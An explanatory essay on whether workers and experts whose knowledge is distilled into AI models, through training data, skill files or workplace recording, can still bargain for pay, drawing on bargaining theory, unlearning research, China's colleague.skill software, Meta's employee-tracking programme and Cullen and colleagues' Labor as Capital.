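# Whether Personal Knowledge Distilled into AI Models Can Remain a Source of Bargaining Power

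## Personal knowledge, distillation and bargaining power

Personal knowledge is what a particular person knows how to do or judge, whether or not anyone has written it down. Examples include a radiologist's ability to spot an odd shadow on a scan and a support agent's sense of when to offer an angry customer a refund. AI developers and employers now put a good deal of this knowledge into AI models by training them on published books and web pages, collecting records of people at work, and paying specialists to write examples and grade answers. A contributor is anyone whose knowledge goes into an AI system in one of these ways, including people who receive nothing for it or do not know it happened.

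Someone who contributes knowledge that another party wants can ordinarily ask for something in return, such as a fee or a say over later use. But once an AI model has learned a skill, it can keep using that skill without the person who supplied it. Whether that person can still bargain depends on exactly what the model learned and on what each side would do without an agreement.

### Know-how and the works it produces

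Explicit knowledge can be put into words, rules or formulas. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained through practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell". Most professional work uses both. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) gives the example of investment banking, where filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but turning the result into advice takes judgement about which model to choose and which anomalies to worry about. Workers believe they have a lot of tacit knowledge. In a survey of 1,039 employed Americans reported in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), more than 80 percent said they knew things about handling clients and managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. People may well overestimate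 how much only they know, so the figure is better evidence of what workers believe than of how much they know.

A work is a product of know-how, such as a textbook, a recorded call or a piece of code. Handing over the work does not hand over the know-how, so a chef who sells a cookbook can still cook. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction within firms, where a departing employee keeps the skill and the organisation keeps the recorded expressions of it. For a long time this protected experts, since reading a surgeon's notes does not make anyone a surgeon. Conventional software did not remove that protection, because programmers had to spell out every rule. But AI learns from examples, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, so a large enough collection of works may yield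 a system that reproduces part of the know-how behind them.

Ide assumes that tacit knowledge passes only through close work with the expert, which makes the expert's time the bottleneck. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, found a way around this bottleneck in maths tutoring. They used 700 short tutoring exchanges, each ending in a pupil's mistake, and the replies that expert teachers would have given. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read sample exchanges and wrote out the decision steps that seemed to lie behind the experts' replies. The researchers then trained novice tutors, in groups of 85 to 99, with these steps, with a framework based on earlier interviews with expert tutors, or with no guidance. The steps inferred from the experts' replies closed more of the gap between novices and experts than the interview-based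 framework did.

The task was narrow (a few lines of text to a child in primary school). GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, although experienced tutors rated 40 of the exchanges as a check. Still, being unable to explain one's skill looks like weak protection in a job that leaves a full written record. It may protect more when developers try to imitate a whole person. Several developers who built imitations of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education consultant who died in March 2026, put the likeness at only 50 to 60 percent, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026).

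### How a model learns, and two meanings of distillation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer adjusts those numbers until the model predicts well across an enormous body of internet text, books and code, and the model acquires a broad command of language and reasoning as a result. Further training uses narrower material. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples, such as the transcripts of a company's best support agents. In training on feedback, people rank or correct the model's answers, and the developer shifts the parameters towards the answers they preferred. Once the model is in use, people can also give it documents, such as a manual or case notes, which it draws on while answering without changing its parameters. Personal knowledge can enter at every one of these stages.

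Distilling a person's knowledge means using records of their work or judgement to make an AI system perform or judge as they would. The phrase is in everyday use in China, where office workers joke about distilling a departed coworker, a habit that spread with a viral software project named colleague.skill. Distillation in this sense does not require training a model, since well-chosen documents and instructions are sometimes enough.

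Model distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is different from distilling a person's knowledge into a model. It affects contributors indirectly. Ekelhart and colleagues place it late in the life of captured expertise, when a successor model can have an ability that began with a worker without ever having contained that worker's material. A contributor might have a contract with the developer of the original model but no relationship with the developer of the successor.

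### What sets the price

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would be worse off without an agreement. It depends on each party's fallback, which is what that party has if the two sides never agree. Economists call this an outside option or a disagreement point. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the example of a house sale. Aruna will not sell for less than £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a gain of £20,000. If both are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. Now suppose that if they don't agree, Aruna would make a profit of £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying a different house. Only £10,000 of the gain then depends on their reaching a deal with each other. Splitting that equally gives a price of £58,000, lower than before because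 Mohan has the better fallback.

The same reasoning puts a price on knowledge. Take a contributor who gives up nothing by agreeing, because the records already exist and nobody else wants to buy them. Then

price = g × (developer's value with the deal − developer's value without it)

where g is the contributor's share of the gain. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a developer with a pathologist's annotated cases and 40 without them, and that g is 0.5. The price is 0.5 × (100 − 40), or 30. The developer trains on the cases, and a year later the pathologist asks for a new fee. If the model has by then learned most of the skill, the developer's value without a new deal is perhaps 95, and the price is 0.5 × (100 − 95), or 2.5. The pathologist is as skilled as ever and the skill is as useful as ever. The fee has dropped by more than nine-tenths because the developer's fallback improved.

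Most contributors give something up, if only their time. If agreeing costs the contributor c, the price becomes c + g × (value with − value without − c), and no deal is possible once c exceeds the difference between the two values. With a fallback of 95, that difference is 5, so a pathologist whose time is worth more than 5 cannot reach a deal with the developer. In practice, bargaining may therefore end without a deal in cases where the simpler formula would give a small fee.

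Muthoo cautions that an outside offer changes the price only if taking it would beat what the bargaining would give anyway. A rival bid of £59,000 does not raise Aruna's price when Mohan is ready to pay £60,000, since nobody believes that she would accept it. Under this rule, a developer with an alternative worth 40 could not push the pathologist's price below 50, the equal split of 100, while an alternative worth 95 would cut the price to 5. The formula above fits better when the developer has what Muthoo calls an inside option, a benefit it receives while bargaining continues, such as revenue from a model it already sells. With a fallback worth 40, the two rules give different prices, 50 and 30, but under both the price falls toward zero as the fallback nears the value of the deal.

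In Muthoo's account, the share g depends on patience and attitude to risk, and the side that is more patient or less averse to risk gets more. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, while a union with a large strike fund can wait. A freelance specialist with rent due this month, facing a company with years of funding, should expect a g well under one half.

### Why one sale can be enough

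An accountant's time is rival, because an hour used by one client is gone. Data is nonrival, so many people can use it at once without using it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) builds its analysis on this property, and the 2019 working-paper version illustrates it with self-driving cars, where the same driving data can train an algorithm that runs in one car, a thousand or a million. Recording expertise makes it nonrival too. Firms have traditionally had to "rent" tacit expertise, as Cullen and colleagues put it, by employing people period after period, but a firm can own and copy a model that has learned from records of the work.

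A tax adviser whose clients bring 500 questions a year can charge 500 times. A developer that buys the record of last year's answers only has to buy it once, however many people later ask the model about their tax. The price could still be high, because the developer will count every future use when valuing the records, and an adviser whose records nobody else could match might ask for a lot. But the adviser has to collect for all those uses in one negotiation, before either side knows how valuable they will be, and may have little left to offer in a second one.

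Nonrivalry also helps sellers, because they can sell the same records to several buyers. Jones and Tonetti find that giving people property rights in their data can bring an economy close to the best available outcome, since owners weigh their privacy against the income from selling widely. But they focus on consumers' data and its efficient use, and an outcome that is efficient for the economy can still be poor for a particular expert. Their model also assumes that sellers, who can resell the same data, cannot commit to a single buyer. A buyer who doubts a promise of exclusivity will not pay much for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) explain a further risk to sellers in *The Economics of AI Training Data*. A buyer cannot judge the quality of data without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible.

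### Who is on the other side

The most obvious counterparty is an AI developer, whose fallback is whatever model it could build from other sources. An employer, by contrast, already pays the contributor a wage and often gathers the records as a by-product of supervision. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 percent of US firms reported collecting data on workers through surveillance tools, and 90 percent of those firms said workers could not opt out. The employer's fallback is the work it could get done with the position empty or filled by a cheaper worker using an AI tool. The worker is bargaining more over next year's pay than over any fee for data.

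Platforms such as discussion sites and publishers' databases hold large collections of other people's work, often under terms of service that few users read, and can sell AI developers access to these collections. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major training-data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 7 paid the people who had created the material. In the other 17, the intermediary kept the money. A platform may therefore have considerable bargaining power based on its users' knowledge while the users have none, so evidence that developers pay for data does not show that contributors receive any of the money.

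### Desert, market value and ownership

Arguments about AI and expertise often conflate bargaining power with what people deserve. Acemoglu and colleagues write of "expertise theft" and reject the view, which they consider widespread in the AI industry, that creators should receive nothing when developers harvest their work. Even if they are right, creators may be unable to make developers pay. The case for new law is strongest where creators deserve a lot but have little bargaining power.

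Market value is closer to bargaining power but still differs from it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that expertise commands a high price in the labour market only if it is scarce and some valuable activity requires it. School crossing guards in the United States keep children alive and earn around $40,000 a year, while air traffic controllers, whose training takes years, earn about $145,000. The economists note that they are not judging ethical worth. But a person whose skill keeps its market value can still have no bargaining power with a particular buyer. A sought-after tutor may still charge families high fees but get nothing from a developer that already has ten years of the tutor's transcripts.

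Legal ownership concerns who may use something or forbid its use. Chen Tianhao, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University, holds that the tacit knowledge workers develop on the job should in principle belong to them, and that employment contracts should set out who may use it. Such a right would affect bargaining by lowering the developer's fallback, which is the value it has without a deal. If the pathologist could make the developer stop using what the model had learned, that value might drop from 95 back towards 40. The right would help the pathologist much less if a hundred others had comparable cases to sell.

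### Four conditions for lasting leverage

A contributor can strike an excellent deal before training and have no leverage afterwards, so the question is about what remains when the model has already learned. Put as an argument, a contributor keeps leverage at that stage only if four things are true:

1. The other side still needs something from the contributor.
2. Others cannot supply it.
3. The contributor can in fact refuse.
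4. Contributors do not undercut one another.

Each of these corresponds to a way the gap between the developer's two values can close. If the model has absorbed everything useful, a further deal adds nothing. A continuing need might come from new cases, changing rules, or expert judgement used to test a model, but it has to be a need for this person's knowledge, not just for someone's signature. Scarcity is separate, because a developer may badly need a skill and still be able to get it from another expert, public text or another model.

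Refusing to share knowledge gives contributors bargaining power only if it changes what the developer ends up with. If a company can lawfully use the material anyway, or has already copied it, a deal gains it nothing and the price is zero. Contributors may also be unable to afford to refuse, or may not want to. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of how knowledge workers share expertise with AI systems, participants were less willing to let their organisation's AI reuse their professional knowledge than to let human professionals do so, but 76.7 percent still authorised the AI. Many wanted notice of later uses and continuing control over them, which suggests that people object less to sharing their knowledge than to losing any say in how it is used afterwards.

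Undercutting is a problem when contributions are substitutes, so that having one lowers the value of adding the next. Suppose ten specialists have similar records, and a model is worth 100 with all ten sets, 98 with any nine and 40 with none. If g is 0.5 and each specialist bargains alone while the other nine sell, each gets 0.5 × (100 − 98), or 1, and the ten together collect 10. If they bargain as one and can hold back all the records, the developer's fallback is 40 and they collect 0.5 × (100 − 40), or 30. The group can collect the extra 20 because it is scarce even though no single specialist is, but only as long as none of them sells separately.

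## Where captured knowledge sits and whether it can be taken back

The ten specialists could hold out for 30 because they still controlled their records. A contributor whose knowledge is already in an AI system can refuse only by taking some of it back, and how much can be taken back depends on how the system stores it. A company can delete a paragraph of instructions in seconds, but it has no comparable way to delete what a model learned from one employee's corrections two years ago.

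Ekelhart and colleagues sort these forms into two layers. The context layer holds material that a system supplies to a model or keeps alongside it, including prompts, document stores, an AI agent's memory of earlier sessions, logs of corrections, and skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The parameter layer holds whatever training has changed, including the parameters (or weights) of a fine-tuned model. It also includes adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a company trains for one purpose and attaches to a larger model, and reward models, which developers train on people's preferences to score new answers automatically. Anyone with access can read a skill file and delete a line, but nobody can open an adapter and find the part that came from a particular nurse.

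### One corrected reply, followed to the end

In Ekelhart and colleagues' main example, a customer-support worker sees that an AI assistant has drafted an unsuitable reply and replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company's log stores both replies and who made the change. At this stage the company could find the contribution and delete it without much trouble.

A quality team then reviews the entry and turns it into a model answer. Software converts that answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the assistant can retrieve it when a similar case comes up. Engineers also pair the rejected draft with the worker's version, as examples of a worse and a better reply, and use such pairs to train an adapter, which the company builds into its next assistant. If the worker resigns, they lose access to the assistant and its stored answers,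 but the company keeps using both.

Ekelhart and colleagues divide such steps into four kinds of transformation, which differ in how far a company can trace a contribution to a person, separate it from other material and withdraw it.

| Transformation | What the system does with the contribution | Attribution | Separation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicative | Copies, indexes or caches it | Usually good for known copies | Good for known copies | Feasible, but incomplete if nobody recorded where the copies went |
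| Derivative | Summarises it, embeds it or generalises from it | Conditional, since one item often has many sources | Possible for the item, harder for one person's judgement within it | Difficult once a summary or profile has fused several sources |
| Parametric | Absorbs it into weights through training | Approximate and contested | Poor, since a company can delete an adapter only as a whole | Limited without retraining or validated unlearning |
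| Propagative | Reproduces the resulting ability in another system, for instance through model distillation | Very poor without records linking the systems | Poor | Uncertain, since deleting the source may not affect the successor |

Keeping the log entry is replicative, embedding the model answer is derivative, training the adapter is parametric and building the successor is propagative. The boundaries are rough, and Ekelhart and colleagues class the quality team's work as derivative in their text but replicative in their diagram. They also ran no experiment, so the grades are judgements about typical systems. But the order is hard to dispute, and it makes timing important. A rule that a company must delete its logs after ninety days does not affect a model the company tuned on those logs in the second week.

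### What deletion leaves in the weights

During training, each example slightly changes a very large number of parameters, so each parameter's final value reflects a very large number of examples. The finished model doesn't need the training files to run. Deleting them stops the company from training on them again but doesn't change the model's parameters.

The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the person's material. That is expensive, and it works only if the company has kept a clean copy of everything else. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, usually by adjusting the trained model until it stops producing the unwanted material. Drawing on *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2025 article by Liu and colleagues, Ekelhart and colleagues do not consider these methods a realistic way to delete one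 contributor's share from an ordinary company system. Approximate unlearning can damage abilities that the company wants to keep, and both developers and outsiders have trouble verifying that it worked. Ekelhart and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye on what language models memorise, and add that someone may still be able to bypass the suppression of an ability, or that the ability may leave traces an audit can find.

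Tests can show that a model no longer reproduces certain passages or answers certain questions, but they can't yet show that one worker's influence is gone. Professional judgement is also harder to remove than memorised text. If three colleagues made the same correction about hardship cases as the worker did, a model retrained without that worker's version would behave much as before. Even perfect unlearning would remove only what that worker alone had added.

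The difficulty of removal could even help a contributor. Suppose a court orders the developer to remove the pathologist's cases from the model worth 95. If the only acceptable method is retraining, which costs 20 and leaves a model worth 40, the developer's fallback is worth 20. With g at 0.5, the pathologist could then get 0.5 × (95 − 20), or 37.5, for permission to leave the model alone, which is more than the 30 on offer before training. If the court instead accepts an approximate method that leaves a model worth 90, the permission would bring only 0.5 × (95 − 90), or 2.5. A right to removal is therefore worth far more when the contributor can insist on proof that the cases are gone. Part of the higher price, though, would reflect the cost of retraining rather than the pathologist's skill.

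### Who can press delete

Knowledge in the context layer is technically easy to remove, but in most workplaces the employer or a software supplier controls the storage. A worker's best methods can be stored in a readable file that the worker has no right to open after leaving.

Ekelhart and colleagues propose three measures that would let a company divide this material however the two sides agreed. The company would record who supplied each item, for what purpose and under what confidentiality as it enters the system, then log every later transformation and successor. It would build tools to separate what a worker could reasonably take when leaving from what belongs to clients or colleagues. For example, an agent's memory entry might store a general lesson and the case behind it as two linked parts, although it is not yet known whether software can split them reliably. When someone left,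 the company would go through an inventory and remove, export or redact each item, noting anything it could not remove from the model's weights.

Current platforms do only part of this record-keeping. Employers have some reason to want it, since without such records they cannot show that a departing worker's export contains no client material. Record-keeping doesn't settle who is entitled to what, and it is much harder to add once the knowledge has spread. A worker who wants a meaningful right to withdraw would have to bargain for it at the start, when few people are thinking about leaving.

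### A colleague in a folder

Under this framework, the software behind the Chinese jokes about distilled coworkers should be an easy case, because it writes text files rather than training a model. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user provides an alias for the target person and a collection of traces, which can include chat logs, emails, work documents, screenshots and exports from workplace apps such as Feishu, DingTalk and Slack. A language model then extracts material about the person's work, such as the order in which an engineer checks code for faults, and about their manner, such as how that engineer pushes back on a bad request.

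The software saves the first kind in a file called work.md and the second in persona.md. It combines them in SKILL.md, which an AI agent can load, and writes separate versions for users who want only the working methods or only the manner. Two other files hold installation details and version history. If a user objects that "he would not say that", the software stores the scene, the wrong response and the right one, then rebuilds the package.

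Users can inspect and delete all of this. But the software archives the old version before every change so that users can go back, so a deleted rule stays in the archive until someone clears it. The same package runs in several agent programs, and users can publish it in a public gallery, which listed 215 skills on 28 May 2026. Users can also build packages that depict other people. Zhou and colleagues recommend consent, limits on retention and voluntary publication, but someone who discovers a package depicting them still has to find every copy.

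It is still unknown how closely a package resembles its subject. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the files exist and work as files. They did not test the resemblance or whether a package improves anyone's work, and they list as an open question whether a colleague's skill file would catch the same problems in a review as the colleague would.

### Refusal at the point of capture

Zhou Tianyi, the 24-year-old researcher who built the software, wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). He was uncomfortable when others adopted it as a way of "refining colleagues". City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) describes a gaming company in Shandong province that used AI in roughly that way. After a human resources specialist left, the company built a system from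 the specialist's chat logs and documents and did not hire a replacement. The specialist had agreed and found it "kind of fun", though a former colleague called the copy "a bit dumb".

Other workers resisted. Within a week of the software's spread, someone released a counter-tool named anti-distillation.skill, which lets employees hand over documents that look complete but contain only generic advice, while they keep the useful insights. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that it drew more than 4 million views, but nobody has counted how many employees used it on real documents. The impulse does extend beyond an online joke, since Cullen and colleagues have measured workers' willingness to hold knowledge back. Still, such a tool can only affect what a worker has yet to hand over, not the years of chat messages already on a company server.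 Ekelhart and colleagues also point out that withholding knowledge from an AI assistant may mean giving up the tool through which the work is organised.

Taking back a copy has proved slow even when it is easy to recognise. Li Yao, a former video editor, found that her old employer was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements without her consent. According to Caixin Global, she spent evenings finding and reporting the videos, but new ones replaced those that were taken down. A worker's judgement is harder to recognise in a shared model than a cloned voice is in a video, and Caixin Global identifies proving that a company trained on a particular employee's data as the biggest legal obstacle. Chinese courts have been more helpful in protecting jobs. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou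 who was dismissed after AI took over his work. The court held the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay him an extra 35,000 yuan (about $5,200). Such a ruling makes replacing a worker more expensive, but it doesn't require the employer to give up any knowledge it has copied.

### What people agree to hand over

The 76.7 percent of participants in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* who authorised reuse by AI were deciding about work they had just done. The researchers gave 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing each a realistic problem from their own field. Human resources staff, for instance, had to handle an employee's complaint about a manager when the employee did not want the complaint on file. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then extracted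 about fifteen points of professional knowledge from each person's answers.

The researchers had randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group decided whether AI systems in an organisation could reuse the material, and the other decided whether human professionals could. In the second group, 30 of the 31 people agreed. The gap between the groups was wider for a real public repository, where 60.0 percent agreed to reuse by AI and 90.3 percent agreed to reuse by people. In the AI group, 43.3 percent released their written reasoning there, compared with 83.9 percent in the other group.

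People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that their expertise gave them, rating this loss at 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.10 in the other group. One participant who wanted continuing control asked for permission that "can be revoked at any time". A company's ability to honour that request would depend on where it put the material, but the researchers had not told participants whether the AI would train on their knowledge or read it from a file. Participants may have consented on the assumption that they could withdraw their consent later.

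The sample was small, and participants earned $10 for about an hour's work with no employer watching. Real employees might be more reluctant, as the researchers suggest, but they might also feel less free to refuse. Few participants checked closely what the model had extracted. Only about a quarter removed any point, and four people in the whole study edited one.

### Meta's recordings

Many employers capture workers' knowledge without asking them. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work apps and websites, and take periodic screenshots, to train AI agents. In an internal memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), the company told employees they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work". TechTarget reported that Meta offered no way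 to opt out and promised not to use the data in performance evaluations.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap Meta's keystroke-tracking programme. Some feared it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared they were training their own replacements. In June Meta partly relented, letting staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and a narrower group opt out fully, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta halted the programme. It was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), but Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that participation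 would be optional if it returned.

The employees won concessions on future recording, and the leak probably did more than the petition to stop it. Meta has not explained how it used some two months of past recordings or whether it trained any model on them. If it did, suspending the recording did not remove what the model had learned. Meta also wanted its models to learn very ordinary skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, which almost anyone with an office job could demonstrate. One engineer's refusal would have made almost no difference to the company, so whatever leverage the staff had came from their numbers and from Meta's embarrassment.

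### Knowledge that stays with the person

Workers might reply that deletion hardly matters, because most of what an experienced professional knows is never recorded. Research on organisations gives some support for this. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites studies in which know-how transferred poorly even between people in the same firm, partly because those who had it could not tell which of their habits produced the good results. The Shandong copy could handle only simple instructions. One participant in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* thought the extracted knowledge would suit straightforward conversations but nothing that required "interpreting nuance".

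But the maths-tutoring experiment suggested that knowledge can be captured even when its holder cannot explain it. Ekelhart and colleagues observe that a long run of decisions to accept or reject an assistant's suggestions reveals a worker's judgement. They cite a call-centre rollout in which an assistant trained on successful agents' conversations passed on their tacit conversational habits.

An employer may also need less of the remaining knowledge than its holder thinks. Bakal describes how Yahoo wrote procedures and technical conventions into 87 skill files for AI agents. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, or about 6 percent of a 40-hour week. These are the engineers' own estimates, in a study by a Yahoo employee, and they do not show that Yahoo could manage without its senior staff. But senior engineers had been spending much of their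 time supplying this kind of background, and a company that can get it from a file has one less reason to meet their terms. Even a mediocre copy gives an employer a better alternative to meeting those terms, and the Shandong firm settled for one that its own staff thought was not very smart.

The objection is most convincing where the decisive part of the work leaves no record. A negotiator who works mainly in person keeps more knowledge from being captured than an equally skilled support agent whose every sentence is logged.

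## What workers can charge after the model has learned

Cullen and colleagues work out how far an AI copy of an employee's skills reduces what the employee can earn. Besides the survey of American workers' undocumented know-how, *Labor as Capital* contains an economic theory of a firm whose staff train an AI simply by working where the firm can record them. The September 2025 draft gives the full theory, and a March 2026 revision reaches the same main conclusions.

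### One firm, two periods

The firm bargains with every worker over a wage in each of two periods. Each worker it hires then decides how much knowledge to use where the firm can see it, and output equals the knowledge used. A worker with a skill of 100 who holds nothing back produces 100. After the first period, the firm trains an AI on its records of that period. In the second, it can fill an empty post with the AI, either alone or used by a low-skilled worker.

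The call-centre rollout that Ekelhart and colleagues cite covered more than 5,000 support workers and used an assistant that had learned from the best of them. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

The second-period wage is an application of the bargaining formula from earlier, for a worker with no other offer:

wage = g × max(skill − AI quality, 0)

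As before, g is the worker's share of the gain from a deal. AI quality is what the AI would produce in the worker's job. If the AI would do at least as well as the worker, the firm gains nothing from a deal and the wage is zero.

Suppose two workers have skills of 100 and 40, g is 0.5, and the AI reaches 80 percent of the best worker's skill. Without AI, the wages are 50 and 20, and the firm produces 140. If both workers share everything in the first period and the firm owns the AI, the AI's quality is 80. The stronger worker still produces 100, but their wage falls to 0.5 × (100 − 80), or 10, a fifth of what it was. The weaker worker's wage falls to zero. Total output rises to 180 because the AI raises output at the weaker worker's post from 40 to 80, and the firm's profit rises from 70 to 170.

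This result follows from three assumptions. The first is that workers' contributions are substitutes, which is plausible for ten support agents who answer the same questions but less so for a surgeon and an anaesthetist. Their records might be worth little without each other's, so either could hold out for a good price.

Cullen and colleagues also assume that the firm cannot write tacit contributions into a contract. It doesn't know what its skilled staff do until it has recorded them, so it can neither demand specific know-how nor pay for each piece a worker reveals. The first-period wage is therefore the same whether a worker reveals a lot or a little.

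Finally, neither the firm nor the worker can commit to future terms, such as a job for life or a promise to stay. They negotiate the second wage after the AI has been built, when the firm has no reason to pay for what the AI has already learned.

In principle, a worker could charge for knowledge before the AI learns it. Suppose nobody can hide knowledge, everyone foresees the AI, and the two periods count equally. Under the theory's bargaining rule, the stronger worker in the example would then earn 96 in the first period instead of 50, because the firm needs that worker's records to build a good AI. Over both periods, the stronger worker would earn 106, slightly more than the 100 available without AI. The weaker worker, whose records add nothing once the firm has the stronger worker's, would earn 20 in total instead of 40. But the firm agrees to the first-period wage before the work begins,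 so a worker who can hide knowledge can accept the higher wage and then hide it.

### Why workers hold back

Anything workers show in the first period can improve the AI they compete with when they bargain over pay in the second. They can protect their later pay by leaving steps undocumented, moving conversations to personal accounts, disguising their prompts or working in ways that are hard to record. This takes effort, but people hid knowledge from colleagues and employers long before AI, and Ekelhart and colleagues cite recent research linking such hiding to fear of automation.

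A worker gains less by hiding knowledge when colleagues reveal theirs. If the weaker worker in the example shows nothing, the stronger one can raise the second-period wage from 10 to 50 by hiding everything. If the weaker worker shows everything, the firm can build an AI of quality 32 whatever the stronger worker hides, and the stronger worker can earn at most 34.

Hiding can hurt both the firm and its workers. Suppose it is free and both workers hide everything. The firm then produces nothing in the first period, the AI learns nothing, and the second period looks as it would have without AI. The firm loses its first-period profit of 70, and the workers lose 70 in wages. Cullen and colleagues prove that this outcome must occur when hiding is free and can be total, every contribution improves the AI, the AI never outperforms any worker, and each side gets some share of the gain. Both sides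 would then be better off if the firm could credibly promise not to train on its workers' data.

Zero output is an extreme result of treating the work and the knowledge it reveals as the same thing. Real workers can often deliver the work while hiding their method. An accountant, for example, can file a correct tax return without explaining how they prepared it.

In the two-worker example the AI can outperform the weaker worker, so the proof does not apply and a milder outcome is also possible. In that outcome, the stronger worker shows a quality of only 40, to match the weaker one, and the AI reaches 32. The AI is worse than both workers and never does any work, but because it is a credible alternative to them, second-period wages fall to 34 and 4. Over two equally weighted periods, the workers earn 78 instead of 140, while the firm makes 142 instead of 140.

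### Two videos and 1,039 workers

To test whether workers would hold back, Cullen and colleagues included an experiment in their survey. They recruited participants in early 2025 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant watched one of two captioned animations, about two minutes long. Both described AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and making slides, but only one explained that AI can learn such tasks from records of people doing them. Before the videos, fewer than one in ten participants had correctly answered all three questions about the role of human work in building AI. The example's wages of 10 and 0, which assume that workers share everything, may therefore be a fair guide to what happens while most workers don't yet understand that role.

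The researchers asked whether participants would give their employer a recorded demonstration, detailed documentation, more monitoring data, work-related messages from personal accounts or their personal AI prompts. They averaged the refusals into a withholding index. People who had learned about AI training on workers' data scored 35 percent higher, but the increase was only from about 0.13 to 0.17, and most people in both groups did not refuse.

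| Outcome | Video without worker data | Video with worker data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding index (0 to 1) | 0.128 | 0.172 | Significant at 5 percent |
| Unwilling to document work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | Significant at 5 percent |
| Unwilling to record a demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% | Not significant |
| Would work more slowly if monitored more | 11.4% | 13.3% | Not significant |
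| Payment wanted for a 100-minute survey to train an AI | $49 | $63 | Not significant |
| Same, after a reminder that others could replace them | $37 | $42 | Not significant |

Participants who got the reminder in the last row were told that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among those who had not heard about training on workers' data, the average request was $12 lower with the reminder. People seem to understand that competition lowers the price they can ask, even when they know little about AI.

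Nearly all of these answers are stated intentions, and people who tell a researcher they would refuse a manager may not do so. The videos also differed in more than one fact. The one about worker data added that employers own the records and that an AI can keep using someone's expertise after they leave, so alarm may explain some of the effect. The participants were not representative of American workers, since 72 percent managed someone and 34 percent belonged to a union. In their March 2026 abstract, Cullen and colleagues describe the survey finding more cautiously, as evidence that workers believe they have valuable knowledge and a good deal of freedom to withhold it.

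The revised paper adds a test with real money, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey answers. Among those who had learned that AI could train on such data, 41 percent turned the money down, compared with 25 percent of the others. This is much better evidence that people will give up money to protect their knowledge. But the participants were refusing a researcher they would never meet, and their jobs did not depend on their choice.

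*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered trial that planned to invite about 5,000 employees of a large consulting firm to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the teams hear that they can earn recognition, career advancement, and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. Employees also say whether their decision would depend on how many similar colleagues take part, which bears directly on the prediction that people share more when others share. The trial runs until July 2027 and has no published results yet.

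### Three ways to change who controls the data

Cullen and colleagues asked the participants who had seen the video about worker data to judge three policies: a ban on using work data to develop AI, a right for each worker to sell their own data, and a right for workers in the same role to decide and sell together. The individual right was the most popular. The paper's text gives its support as about 70 percent, but the chart shows 63.8 percent, with 46 percent for each of the other two policies. However, 69 percent of participants would not accept any pay cut to get the policy they preferred.

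In the theory, the three policies differ in what the firm has left if bargaining fails. Applied to the example with skills of 100 and 40, they give these second-period results:

| Arrangement | Output | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Firm | Do workers gain by hiding knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the data | 140 | 50 | 20 | 70 | No |
| Firm owns the AI, workers share everything | 180 | 10 | 0 | 170 | Yes |
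| Each worker owns their data | 180 | 54 | 0 | 126 | No |
| Workers own the data together | 180 | 90 between them | 90 between them | 90 | No, if sharing more never lowers a member's pay |

A ban restores the old wages and removes any reason to hide knowledge. It also gives up the extra 40 of output the AI would have produced, so workers can't claim a share of it.

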